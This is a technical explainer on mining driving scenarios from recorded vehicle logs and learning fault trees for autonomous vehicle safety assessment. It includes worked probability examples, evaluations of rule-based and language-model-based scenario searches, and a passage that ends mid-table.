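# Mining driving scenarios and learning fault trees from recorded data for autonomous vehicle safety

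## Scenarios, driving logs and fault trees

Scenario mining and fault tree learning both extract safety knowledge about automated vehicles from recorded data. Scenario mining searches driving recordings for every occurrence of a situation that engineers want to test, such as another car pulling in close ahead. Fault tree learning uses records of a system that sometimes fails to infer which combinations of faults cause the failure. Its result is a fault tree, a kind of diagram that reliability engineers have drawn by hand since the 1960s. Both methods bear on how a manufacturer can show beforehand that a vehicle is safe enough to drive without a human watching.

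Showing statistically that an automated vehicle is safe would take too much driving. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles in the United States to show with enough confidence that automated vehicles have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers by a set factor. For a motorway system in Germany, it cites about 6.6 billion kilometres. Much of that distance would provide no useful information, since long stretches of a typical motorway trip are uneventful. Developers therefore divide driving into short situations and test those, but the number of possible situations is unlimited, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

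### What a driving log holds

A driving log is the time-stamped record of one drive. It contains camera images, radar returns and, on many vehicles, point clouds from a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also contains the vehicle's speed, steering and position, and often the driving software's output, such as the objects it detected and the path it planned. Engineers call the recorded or tested vehicle the ego vehicle.

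Raw sensor data consist of pixels and echoes that don't identify objects such as cars. Perception software detects objects in each image or radar sweep, merges the detections from different sensors into one estimated position per object, and links those positions over time. The linked positions of one road user form a track. Human annotators can also produce tracks by marking the same object in successive frames.

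de Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, worked with a typical small set of this kind: four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, from one car with three radars and one camera. The camera images gave the distance to the lane markings. Radar and camera together gave the positions of surrounding vehicles and their speed relative to the ego vehicle, to which the researchers added the ego vehicle's own speed. Satellite positioning and a street map showed whether the car was on a motorway. To the left and right of the car lay zones that no sensor covered, and when another vehicle entered one, the software predicted its position until it came back into view. So a track is an estimate, and parts of it can be guesswork. In one stretch glare near a flyover wiped out the lane markings while the car was changing lanes.

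Riedmaier and colleagues describe a method in which a drone films traffic from above and software extracts every vehicle's path. This method needs no costly test car and does not affect how people drive. But the drone covers only about 400 metres of road, which is short for motorway manoeuvres.

### Scenarios and scenario categories

De Gelder and colleagues define a scenario as a quantitative description of the ego vehicle, its activities or goals, its static surroundings and the other road users, together with all the events that matter to the ego vehicle. A scenario category describes the same things qualitatively. One category is the cut-in, in which another vehicle changes into the ego vehicle's lane and becomes the vehicle directly ahead. A particular cut-in, with its speeds, distances and timing, is a scenario in that category. Researchers have not agreed on how long a scenario lasts,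 but in Riedmaier and colleagues' experience it is typically around ten seconds.

Scenario mining is the task of finding all the scenarios in a set of logs that belong to a given category. Recall is the share of scenarios in the category that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that belong to the category. The four hours of driving contained 36 cut-ins. The search by de Gelder and colleagues, which looks for combinations of automatically assigned tags, also returned 36 results, of which 33 were real cut-ins. Recall and precision were therefore both 33/36, or 92%.

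Precision and recall came out equal by coincidence. A search that returned every lane change in the log would catch nearly all the cut-ins but also return many false hits. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone has to know about the cut-ins that the search missed, while precision only requires checking the results. With 36 events, one more miss would have lowered recall by almost three percentage points. In all three misses, the sensors had not detected the other vehicle at the time because a third vehicle hid it or it came out of a blind zone.

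A category is too vague to run in a simulator, while a single recorded cut-in is too particular to express a requirement. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail to cover the distance between them. A cut-in, with figures chosen here for illustration, looks like this at each level:

- A functional scenario uses words from an agreed vocabulary. On a two-lane motorway, a car moves from the left lane into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it.
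- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The ego vehicle drives at 80 to 130 km/h, the other car is up to 40 km/h slower, and the gap between them is 5 to 60 metres. Probability distributions and conditions that link the parameters can be part of it.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value per parameter: 110 km/h, 20 km/h slower, a gap of 14 metres.

Every word in a scenario description has to be translated into a numerical condition. Menzel and colleagues follow one example through the levels, in which a car follows a truck through a motorway curve. "Follows" becomes the requirement that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A logical scenario with continuous parameter ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and they still have to add what the vehicle should do.

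De Gelder uses "scenario" for roughly a concrete scenario and "scenario category" for roughly a functional one. Recorded driving helps to define the logical scenarios between these two levels. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers record a motorway drive, identify concrete scenarios in the data, and assign each to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values, or create a new logical scenario if none fits. With enough recordings, they can replace the ranges with distributions.

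The terms are still not quite settled. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) finds confusion over the word "concrete" and distinguishes scenarios that are concrete at the level of trajectories from those that are concrete at the level of attributes. This distinction matters in practice for mined data. A log holds the whole path of each tracked vehicle, but the three numbers in the cut-in above fit many different paths, and a smooth lane change may be much easier to handle than an abrupt one.

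### Faults, errors and failures

The standard definitions of failure, error and fault come from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

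Suppose a vehicle's software contains a fault, a mistake in the code for streets with tram tracks. The fault is dormant on all other streets. On a street with tram tracks, it becomes active and produces an error, such as a wrong position for a pedestrian in the computer's memory. If the vehicle then does not brake, that is a failure. If an independent emergency brake stops the car in time, the error, like many others, does not cause a failure.

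People who draw fault trees use the words "failure" and "fault" a little differently. The slides *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) define a failure as the breakdown of a basic component and a fault as any undesired state, including that of a working component that received the wrong command. A lamp with a burnt-out bulb has failed, while an intact lamp that is dark because a computer wrongly opened the switch is in a fault state.

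### A fault tree with three events

A fault tree starts from one system failure, the top event, and works down to basic events, the lowest-level faults the analyst chooses to distinguish. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one input does.

A vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian if its camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, or if its planner fails. The planner is the software that decides what the vehicle does next.

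```
Vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian  [OR]
├── Planner fails
└── Pedestrian goes undetected  [AND]
    ├── Camera misses the pedestrian
    └── Lidar misses the pedestrian
```

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses a tree of the same shape for a canal lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the online public and the operator both fail to act.

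The structure function specifies whether the top event occurs for each combination of basic events. For the pedestrian tree, it is planner OR (camera AND lidar). The three basic events have eight possible combinations. For the last column below, we assume that the events occur independently in each encounter with a pedestrian, with probabilities of 0.01 for a camera miss, 0.02 for a lidar miss and 0.0001 for a planner failure.

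| Camera misses | Lidar misses | Planner fails | Vehicle fails to brake | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 0.97010298 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.00979902 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.01979802 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.00019998 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.00009702 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.00000098 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.00000198 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.00000002 |

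A cut set is any set of basic events that causes the top event, and the tree has five. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed to cause the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one with the planner fault alone and one with the camera and lidar faults together. These two fully determine when the top event occurs, because in a standard fault tree a further fault never repairs the system, a property Caltais and colleagues call coherence. If a minimal cut set contains only one event, the design has no backup for that fault.

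The probability of the top event can be calculated gate by gate, using the formulas that *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives for trees without shared branches. At an AND gate, the input probabilities are multiplied: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. At an OR gate, the probability is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur: 1 − (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.0001) = 0.00029998. This is about three failures in 10,000 encounters, and the five failing rows of the table add up to the same figure. The planner accounts for a third of the total, although it fails a hundred times less often than the camera misses.

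Engineers rarely know such probabilities precisely. Dang and colleagues point to missing data and disagreement among experts. If the planner's true probability were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the top event would be four times as likely.

The other weak point is the assumption that basic events are independent. Dang and colleagues call this assumption standard because the gates capture all dependencies, but the gates capture only those the analyst has drawn. If camera and lidar share a power supply, its loss belongs in the tree as a basic event under both sensors. That event is then a minimal cut set on its own, and multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities at the AND gate no longer gives the right answer. A common cause such as fog, which can impair both sensors at once, also makes the product 0.01 × 0.02 too small.

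The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) warns against trusting very small calculated probabilities. Suppose an analyst considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and leaves out those of about 1 in 10,000. Duplicating the components reduces the calculated risk to 1 in a million, but the omitted events are as likely as before and now account for most of the actual risk, so the system looks a hundred times safer than it is. According to the handbook, a result such as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail in some way that nobody considered.

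### Failure without a broken part

The pedestrian tree does not show why the camera misses the pedestrian. A connector may have come loose, or the camera and software may work as built and still not detect a person in dark clothes at dusk. Riedmaier and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which deals with hazards from technical faults in hardware or software, from safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies when no technical failure is present. The definition of failure by Avižienis and colleagues covers both, since a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

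Classical fault trees suit the loose connector much better than the pedestrian missed because of dark clothes, since their arithmetic was developed for components that break. In the usual formula, given by Ericson, a component with a constant failure rate λ fails within an operating time T with probability 1 − e^(−λT). A part that fails once in a million hours therefore has a chance of about 0.001 of failing within a thousand. Missing a pedestrian at dusk has no such rate, because the chance depends on light, clothing and distance and hardly at all on hours of use. The camera may detect the same person a second later, and a mechanic who inspected the camera afterwards would find nothing wrong.

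A basic event must also either occur or not, but whether a late detection counts as a miss depends on the vehicle's speed. Detecting a pedestrian half a second late is a miss at 100 km/h but not at 20 km/h. Engineers can use a parts list to identify components that might break, but no such list exists for situations that exceed what a sensor can do.

### Where scenarios and fault trees meet

Aircraft engineers had a partial remedy early on. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, which replaced a January 1966 edition, adds a third gate to AND and OR. The INHIBIT gate's output occurs only if the input event occurs and a stated condition holds. For example, a steering fault during take-off takes an aircraft off the runway only if the resulting swing is more than the controls can correct. The guide also treats the environment as a source of events with their own probabilities, and suggests using regional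 weather statistics to estimate the chance of severe icing.

For a road vehicle, the condition is a scenario. The camera's 0.01 is an average over all encounters with pedestrians, and it hides large differences between a crossing at noon and one at night between parked vans. One can instead work out the tree separately for each scenario category and weight the results:

P(top event) = sum over all categories of [share of encounters in the category × P(top event within the category)]

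Mining driving logs shows how often each scenario category occurs, which is its exposure, and the fault tree describes how faults combine to cause a failure within each category. Engineers can also use the tree to decide what to look for in the logs. Because the camera and lidar form a minimal cut set, they can search for situations that are hard for both sensors.

### Building both by hand

Experts have long built fault trees without learning algorithms. According to Ericson, H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the US Air Force around 1961 to examine the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. (Boeing gives the year as 1962.) Boeing applied the method to the whole missile from 1964 and to commercial aircraft from about 1966.

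According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986 because an early calculation for the Apollo programme had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Ericson writes that the nuclear industry adopted fault trees in the 1970s, while Stamatelatos and colleagues date that industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The chemical, software and robotics industries followed.

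Boeing's guide divides the work into six steps. The analysts define the undesired event, learn how the system works and how people will use it, construct the tree, collect failure data, compute the probability, and study the results. Constructing the tree takes the most skill. Ericson's rule is to write down, at each gate, the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above, without skipping a stage, and then to repeat the step for each cause until only component failures remain. Boeing recommends that a mixed group of engineers construct the tree, with specialists from other disciplines as consultants. Ericson cautions that a fault tree covers only the failures that bear on its top event, and that it records a perception of reality.

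Scenario lists have a similar origin. Menzel and colleagues report that experts analyse hazardous scenarios by hand, in ordinary language, combining a driving situation with a malfunction. The experts then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and how well the people involved could control it. Experts from different fields describe the same situation in different detail, so Menzel and colleagues ask for a shared vocabulary. Some groups store the vocabulary in an ontology, a structured catalogue of terms and their relations. Software generates the combinations from this catalogue, so reviewers only have to check the catalogue itself.

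### What the data-driven routes need

Critics of hand-built fault trees object mainly to the labour they require and their unreliability. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, call manual construction time-consuming and prone to human error, and add that it can leave trees for complex industrial systems incomplete or inconsistent. They see the growing supply of inspection and monitoring data as an opportunity. Verkuil (2022), in *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, calls the expert practice resource-intensive, subjective and error-prone. These complaints are plausible, but both papers propose an alternative to expert trees, and they support the complaints by citing earlier literature, not by counting errors in those trees. The argument for using recorded data is more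 direct for driving scenarios, because experts can list situations they have thought of but need observations to know how often each one happens.

A scenario search needs logs with usable tracks, some information about the road, and a description of the category precise enough for software to match. The logs must also be broad, because nobody can extract a situation that the fleet never encountered. Riedmaier and colleagues state that generating scenarios from driving data requires a data set that is as comprehensive as possible.

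Fault tree learning needs a table, which in *Fault Trees from Data* (2019) has one row for each observation of the entire system and one column for the value of each event, without any timing. The pedestrian table above has this form once its probabilities are removed. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues assume that every row records all basic events and the top event as 0 or 1, and that an additional fault never turns a failure back into a success. They also assume that the data contain every combination of basic events and no wrong entries.

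Driving logs fall far short of this. With the probabilities above, the row in which all three faults coincide would appear about once in 50 million encounters. Coherence makes that row unnecessary, because the camera and lidar faults together already cause the failure. But the row that shows this, in which those two faults occur without the planner fault, appears only about once in 5,000 encounters, and the row with the planner fault alone appears about once in 10,000. Learning a tree with three events therefore requires tens of thousands of labelled encounters.

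Labeling is also difficult because driving logs don't record events such as "camera missed the pedestrian". To label such an event, someone has to know that a pedestrian was there, and the usual evidence is a detection by the camera or the lidar. When both miss, the vehicle's object list contains no pedestrian, and the encounter can be added to the table only if an annotator finds the person in the raw images or another source, such as the test driver's report, shows that it took place.

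## Scenario search with tags and rules

A cut-in is much easier to label than a missed pedestrian because it shows in the tracks of the vehicles involved, so engineers can write rules to recognise it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that scenario extraction still relies heavily on rules, logic and statistics rather than on learned features. The 2020 method by de Gelder and colleagues is an early example that is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

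### From measurements to tags

Software first attaches tags such as "braking" or "changing lane left" to each vehicle at each moment, then searches the tags for the combination that defines a scenario category. Many categories can share a tag, so a new category often needs only a new combination rather than a new detection algorithm.

To detect acceleration, one could set a threshold on the measured acceleration, but sensor noise would set it off. De Gelder and colleagues compare speeds instead. Their data have 100 samples per second, and at every sample the software subtracts the lowest speed of the past second from the current speed. A car that is not already accelerating starts to do so when three conditions hold:

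- Its speed has risen by at least 0.1 m/s within the past second.
- Its speed does not fall below the current value in the coming second.
- Its speed changes by more than 1 m/s in total before the acceleration ends.

The acceleration ends once the speed gain over a full second drops below 0.1 m/s. The software detects deceleration the same way, using the highest recent speed. Everything else counts as cruising, but the software merges any cruising stretch shorter than four seconds into the activities around it. So a driver who speeds up from 100 to 103 km/h is cruising, while one who reaches 104 km/h can count as accelerating.

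A camera measures the ego vehicle's distance to the lane line on each side, and a lane change appears as a jump in these distances. As the car moves left, the left line comes closer until the car crosses it. That line then becomes the right line, and the next one over becomes the left line. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the distance to the left line jumps from almost zero to about 3.5 metres between two samples. The rule requires a jump of more than one metre on both sides. The software then searches backwards and forwards from the crossing for the points where the sideways speed was below 0.25 m/s, which mark the start and end of the lane change. If glare hides the lines during the crossing, the software compares the last distances before the gap with the first ones after it.

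For other vehicles, the software detects only lane changes into and out of the ego vehicle's lane. It estimates each vehicle's distance from the lines of that lane, and when the sign of a distance changes, the vehicle has crossed that line. Other tags record whether a vehicle is ahead or behind, which lane it is in, and whether it is the leader. The leader is the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane, if its time headway (the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed) is below a set limit.

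### The cut-in as a sequence of tags

A scenario category is a sequence of tag combinations. The cut-in has two:

| | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | changing lane (left or right), not the leader | changing lane (left or right), leader |
| Ego vehicle | following its lane | following its lane |
| Surroundings | motorway | motorway |

All the tags in one column must apply at the same sample, and the second column must follow directly after the first. These conditions define a cut-in more precisely than the word alone. The search excludes cases where the ego vehicle is changing lanes when another car pulls in ahead. It also excludes cases where the other car pulls in so far ahead that it doesn't count as the leader before its lane change is over.

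### The four-hour test

Different drivers took one instrumented car along a prescribed route, and the researchers compared the search results with what had happened on the road. The search found 33 of 36 cut-ins, with three false alarms, and 18 of 19 cases of "overtaking before lane change", with no false alarms.

All seven errors came from the measurements; the rules were applied correctly. In all four misses, the sensors had not detected the other vehicle, three times because it came out of a blind zone beside the car. The three false alarms came from inaccurate lane-line distances, which can make a car that is keeping its lane appear to cross a line. Vehicles are in the blind zones beside the car just before they cut in closely, so the search probably misses the tightest cut-ins more often than the harmless ones.

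Thirty-six cases are also very few. Under the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, 33 out of 36 gives a range of about 78% to 97% for the true recall. For 18 out of 19, the range is about 75% to 99%. Narrowing the first range to two percentage points either way would take more than 700 labelled cut-ins, or about 80 hours of driving at the rate seen in the test. Even then, the interval would apply only to similar drives with the same sensors.

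### From four hours to public datasets

The Dutch research organisation TNO now uses the same two steps, tagging and searching, to fill its scenario database, StreetWise. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, report that StreetWise identifies dozens of scenario categories automatically. These cover most of what happens on motorways but much less of city traffic. The tags now form trees, in which "driving forward" branches into accelerating, decelerating and keeping speed, so users can define categories as broadly or narrowly as they need. TNO also grades each category on a five-level maturity scale. Level three requires working search rules, and level four requires initial figures on their precision and recall.

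Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset*, took the approach into cities with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 9.1-second traffic recordings. They added tags for turning, standing still and approaching a crosswalk. Another new tag, "estimated collision", applies when two road users would overlap at the same moment within five seconds if both kept their current speed and rate of turn. The search returned 215,090 scenarios in three categories:

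- a vehicle turning left on a collision course with an oncoming one
- a vehicle and a cyclist passing each other closely
- a pedestrian crossing a vehicle's lane on a collision course

Guo and colleagues checked 116 of these at random and found no errors. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be about 2.6%, or some 5,500 wrong results. The sample also doesn't measure misses. They tested for those only in 30 simulated recordings that they had made to fit the three categories, and the search found everything. But it allowed a turn to last up to 20 seconds in the simulations and 9.1 seconds in the Waymo data, so the slowest rotation that counted as a turn was 2.25 degrees per second in the simulations and 4.9 in the Waymo data.

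Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024), in *scenario.center*, describe a complete pipeline for urban traffic, built at RWTH Aachen University. It works in stages:

1. Converters bring recordings from different sources into one format with minimum quality requirements.
2. Software analyses the map, finds intersections and works out how lanes relate to each other.
3. It assigns every road user to a lane and cuts each vehicle's drive into segments according to the infrastructure, such as the passage through one intersection.
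4. Within each segment, expert-defined algorithms detect events, which are single moments, and base scenarios, which are relations between two road users over a period, such as following.
5. Users search the results through a graphical interface, in which they can also ask for sequences, for example approaching a cyclist and right afterwards following one.
6. The database exports the matches as files that simulators can run.

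The pipeline extracted 59,253 base scenarios and more than 3.5 million events from 13,499 tracks at four intersections. The team checked 150 base scenarios by hand and found no errors of type or timing. As with the Waymo data, this check puts an upper bound of about 2% on the false alarm rate but doesn't show how many scenarios the pipeline missed.

Two papers from 2026 did count misses, and they report weaker results. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026) starts a new scenario whenever the ego vehicle changes lane or makes a sustained change of speed. Roßberg and colleagues labelled 100 vehicles by hand in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their rules found 109 of the 119 changes, a recall of 92%, but also produced 38 false alarms, for a precision of 74%. A drone has no blind zones beside the car,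 so poor visibility can't explain many of these errors. Slow changes of speed have no clear beginning, even for a human annotator, so Roßberg and colleagues accepted any detection within a two-second window.

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, searched 850 fifteen-second recordings from the public Argoverse 2 dataset. They turn every camera frame into a graph whose nodes are road users and lanes and whose edges are relations such as "in the same lane". They then write the cut-in as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events: a vehicle drives in the adjacent right lane until it is partly in the ego vehicle's lane, and stays there until it is directly ahead and close. For the 64 cut-ins in their benchmark, the results depended heavily on the data behind the graphs:

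| Data behind the graphs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | 39% | 28% |
| With annotated positions and speeds | 85% | 78% |
| With a detailed map as well | 94% | 78% |

Many of the misses came from broken tracks. If the tracking software gives a car a new number halfway through the manoeuvre, the data contain two cars, neither of which completes a cut-in. In dense traffic, the search also picked out the wrong vehicle at the right time. For following within 60 metres, recall rises from 49% to 77% if the choice of vehicle is ignored. The benchmark applies the same definitions to annotated tracks and maps, and a person checked only a sample. Ramdhan and colleagues therefore measured agreement between two sets of rules, and a poor definition of a cut-in would affect both.

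### Selecting by danger

Most scenarios in these collections are harmless, so engineers often filter them by how close they came to an accident. The most common measure is time to collision, the distance to the other road user divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972. If a car travelling at 90 km/h cuts in 14 metres ahead of one travelling at 110 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) and the time to collision is about 2.5 seconds. Related measures include the time left before braking must begin.

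If the other car drives at the same speed as the ego vehicle, the gap is still 14 metres, less than half a second of headway, but the closing speed is zero and time to collision is infinite. A filter based on time to collision would discard the scenario, although the ego vehicle would have almost no time to react if the other car braked. De Gelder and colleagues explain in the StreetWise report that time to collision assumes a constant relative speed and applies only when one road user is approaching another.

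Tags based on predicted paths can have similar problems. *Why Braking?* (2025), which extends the tags of Guo and colleagues, shows a case in which the "estimated collision" tag misses the vehicle that made the ego vehicle brake. To fix this, it adds a tag that compares the whole areas the two vehicles would cover over the next few seconds, whether or not they would be in the same place at the same time.

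Another way to assess a scenario is to count the ego vehicle's escape routes. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) describes a case where an additional car changes neither the time to collision nor the closest distance but blocks an escape route. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues had already used this idea to rank scenarios. From the vehicle's position, speed and heading, their software calculates every place it could reach in the next time step within its steering and acceleration limits, on a grid with half-metre cells. The software discards places that are off the road or occupied by another vehicle, repeats the calculation from each remaining place, and finally counts the surviving paths.

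The ranking combines five measures: the inverse of the number of safe paths, the share of on-road paths that end in a collision, the average and the minimum effort of steering and accelerating along the safe paths, and how narrow those paths are. For scenarios that ended in a crash, a sixth measure gives the last moment the vehicle could have avoided it. A scenario with no safe path is of little use as a test, since every driving system would fail it, so the software moves the starting point back until a safe path exists.

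Ghodsi and colleagues applied the ranking to three-second stretches of rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The scores were close together, which is plausible for dense traffic where everyone brakes a lot. They describe a strong correlation between their measures and human intuition, but they support this by discussing three simulated examples. Average effort was high for both the hardest and the easiest simulated scenarios, because an open road allows many elaborate paths as well as simple ones. Each measure is scaled to its range within the set of scenarios being compared, so the same scenario can get a different score in a different set.

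A more basic limitation is that the calculation keeps all the other vehicles on their recorded paths. If the ego vehicle brakes and the driver behind would have braked too, the calculation still counts a collision. Ghodsi and colleagues built a version that allows for such reactions, but it was too slow and needed too much memory.

The same counting can be done for each road user separately. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) rates each one by how much it reduces the ego vehicle's safe choices, and uses the ratings to find rare hazards in existing datasets.

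Unlike categories, danger measures can pick out a situation that has no name. But they still need tracks. A pedestrian the sensors never detected has no track from which to compute a time to collision or a blocked path, so a near miss with that pedestrian gets the same score as an empty road.

### Grouping without predefined categories

Clustering could remove the need for a list of categories. An algorithm describes each scenario by a set of numbers and groups scenarios with similar numbers, and a person can then inspect the groups. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (2025) does this with a neural network that condenses each scenario, whatever its length, into one vector. In experiments on the nuPlan dataset, this method grouped related scenarios without labels. An engineer can also use such vectors to retrieve the nearest neighbours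 of an interesting scenario.

Grouping scenarios by similarity is difficult because "similar" can mean many things. Roßberg and colleagues grouped 16,768 motorway lane changes by the ego vehicle into 64 clusters. To test the clusters, they copied some of the scenarios and added a distant vehicle that did not influence the ego vehicle. A useful grouping should keep each copy in the same cluster as its original, but only 7% of the copies stayed there. When they also trained the network to predict the type of manoeuvre, as defined by their own rules, and how strongly each vehicle influenced the ego vehicle, the share rose to 57%.

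They also report that the guided clusters mixed fewer kinds of manoeuvre. This evidence is weaker because the measure comes from a classifier that, going by their description, isn't trained when the guidance is off. But the test with the added vehicle is convincing by itself. Without expert knowledge, the groups mostly reflected details that don't matter for driving, and even with it, more than four in ten copies moved to another cluster.

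Clustering also depends on human choices. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), the coverage of clustering methods depends on how complete their predefined features are. For example, clustering won't separate wet roads from dry ones if no feature describes the weather.

### Unwritten categories and arbitrary thresholds

A tag-based search finds only the kinds of scenario that someone has defined. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measured how much this leaves out. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in the highD recordings as the ego vehicle in turn and searched for ten scenario categories. The search found over 200,000 scenarios, including 2,992 cut-ins. About a quarter of all moments belonged to no scenario, because either no other vehicle was nearby or none did anything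 that matched a definition.

Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised coverage to 100%. However, this category gives hardly any information about what happened in the moments it covers, and the researchers warn that generic categories can give full coverage while important information is lost. Motorways are also an easy case, since traffic there consists of a handful of manoeuvres.

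Thresholds have a similar effect within a category. Ramdhan and colleagues searched the same recordings for car-following with two distance limits. The benchmark contained 1,370 cases with a limit of 30 metres and 1,948 with a limit of 60 metres, or 42% more. Both counts are correct for their limit, so anyone who uses mined counts as frequencies has to know which limit produced them. Roßberg and colleagues reduce the problem by applying several thresholds in parallel, although someone still has to choose the values. In their method, either a weak acceleration over four seconds or a stronger one over a single second counts as a change.

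A mined scenario set still depends on experts, even though it comes from recorded data. Engineers define the categories and set the limits, and the recordings supply the instances and their measured values. These measurements correct an expert's mistaken idea of how a typical cut-in unfolds, but the search doesn't reveal situations the expert never thought to define.

Some situations also can't be described with tags derived from tracks. Ramdhan and colleagues give the example of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended, behaviour that led the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate Waymo. The tracks show that bus only as a large stationary vehicle, so the researchers had to use a vision model to recognise the sign by asking it questions about the camera images. None of the school buses in their 850 recordings had stopped with its sign out, so they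 tested the search on seven dashcam videos from the internet.

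## Scenario search with language and vision models

To search for a new scenario category, an engineer normally has to write new rules or combine existing tags. A language model can instead turn a sentence typed by the engineer into a search program. Vision models can add details that object tracks leave out, such as the stop sign on a school bus.

Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from one benchmark, *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025), which has 10,000 queries for the 1,000 short logs of the Argoverse 2 dataset. The researchers presented a revised version at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Each query pairs a description with a log, so the same description can appear with several logs. The logs total only about 4.2 hours, roughly as much as the drives by de Gelder and colleagues, but they come from six US cities and include lidar, seven surround cameras,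 detailed maps and annotated tracks for 30 types of object. According to Argoverse's guide *Scenario Mining*, a search has to determine whether the described scenario occurs in the log, when it starts and ends, and which road users take part.

### Programs first, sentences second

Davidson and colleagues generated programs first and then descriptions of them. They took a list of 80 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, and wrote 28 atomic functions that cover the simple actions and relations in those scenarios. Some functions check whether a road user is performing an action, such as turning or accelerating. Others check a relation between two road users, such as being in the same lane, and a few combine results with "and", "or" and "not". The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then combined these functions into programs and wrote a sentence describing each one.

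The researchers ran the programs on the annotated tracks of all 1,000 logs and obtained more than 50,000 matches. From these they chose 8,000 that were as varied as possible and added 2,000 random pairs in which the described scenario did not occur.

Davidson and colleagues report that about 70% of the generated scenarios were usable, so people had to check them by comparing each sentence with its code and watching clips of the matches. One program for "car following a bicyclist" also returned cars and bicycles travelling in opposite directions, because it only required the moving car to be behind the moving bicycle in the same lane. Checking and correcting a definition took about three minutes, and the whole job took 200 hours, which is enough time for about 4,000 definitions.

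As in the manual checks of rule-based searches, missed scenarios could go unnoticed. When a program failed to detect a scenario, there was no clip to watch, so the benchmark could wrongly list that scenario as absent.

Annotators also searched the validation and test videos for interactions that no combination of functions could capture, and they labelled weather and lighting. In the 2025 version, Davidson and colleagues report 120 manually defined queries and 9,880 generated ones.

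### From a sentence to a program

Davidson and colleagues propose a search method, RefProg, in which perception software produces tracks from the lidar and camera data. Separately, a language model receives the scenario description, the documentation of the functions, a list of object types and some examples, and writes a Python program. The program then runs on the tracks without anyone checking the code.

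A program for "vehicle being crossed by a jaywalking pedestrian" could look like this, with function names from the RefAV library:

```
vehicles   = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, "VEHICLE")
people     = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, "PEDESTRIAN")
on_street  = on_road(people, log_dir)
jaywalkers = scenario_not(at_pedestrian_crossing)(on_street, log_dir)
crossed    = being_crossed_by(vehicles, jaywalkers, log_dir)
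output_scenario(crossed, description, log_dir, output_dir)
```

Each line produces a set of tracks and the times at which they qualify. Suppose a log shows the ego vehicle, a car, a parked van and three pedestrians. Pedestrian 1 stays on the pavement, pedestrian 2 uses a crosswalk, and pedestrian 3 crosses the road in front of the car, far from any crosswalk.

| Result | What it contains |
|---|---|
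| vehicles | ego vehicle, car and van, for the whole log |
| people | pedestrians 1, 2 and 3, for the whole log |
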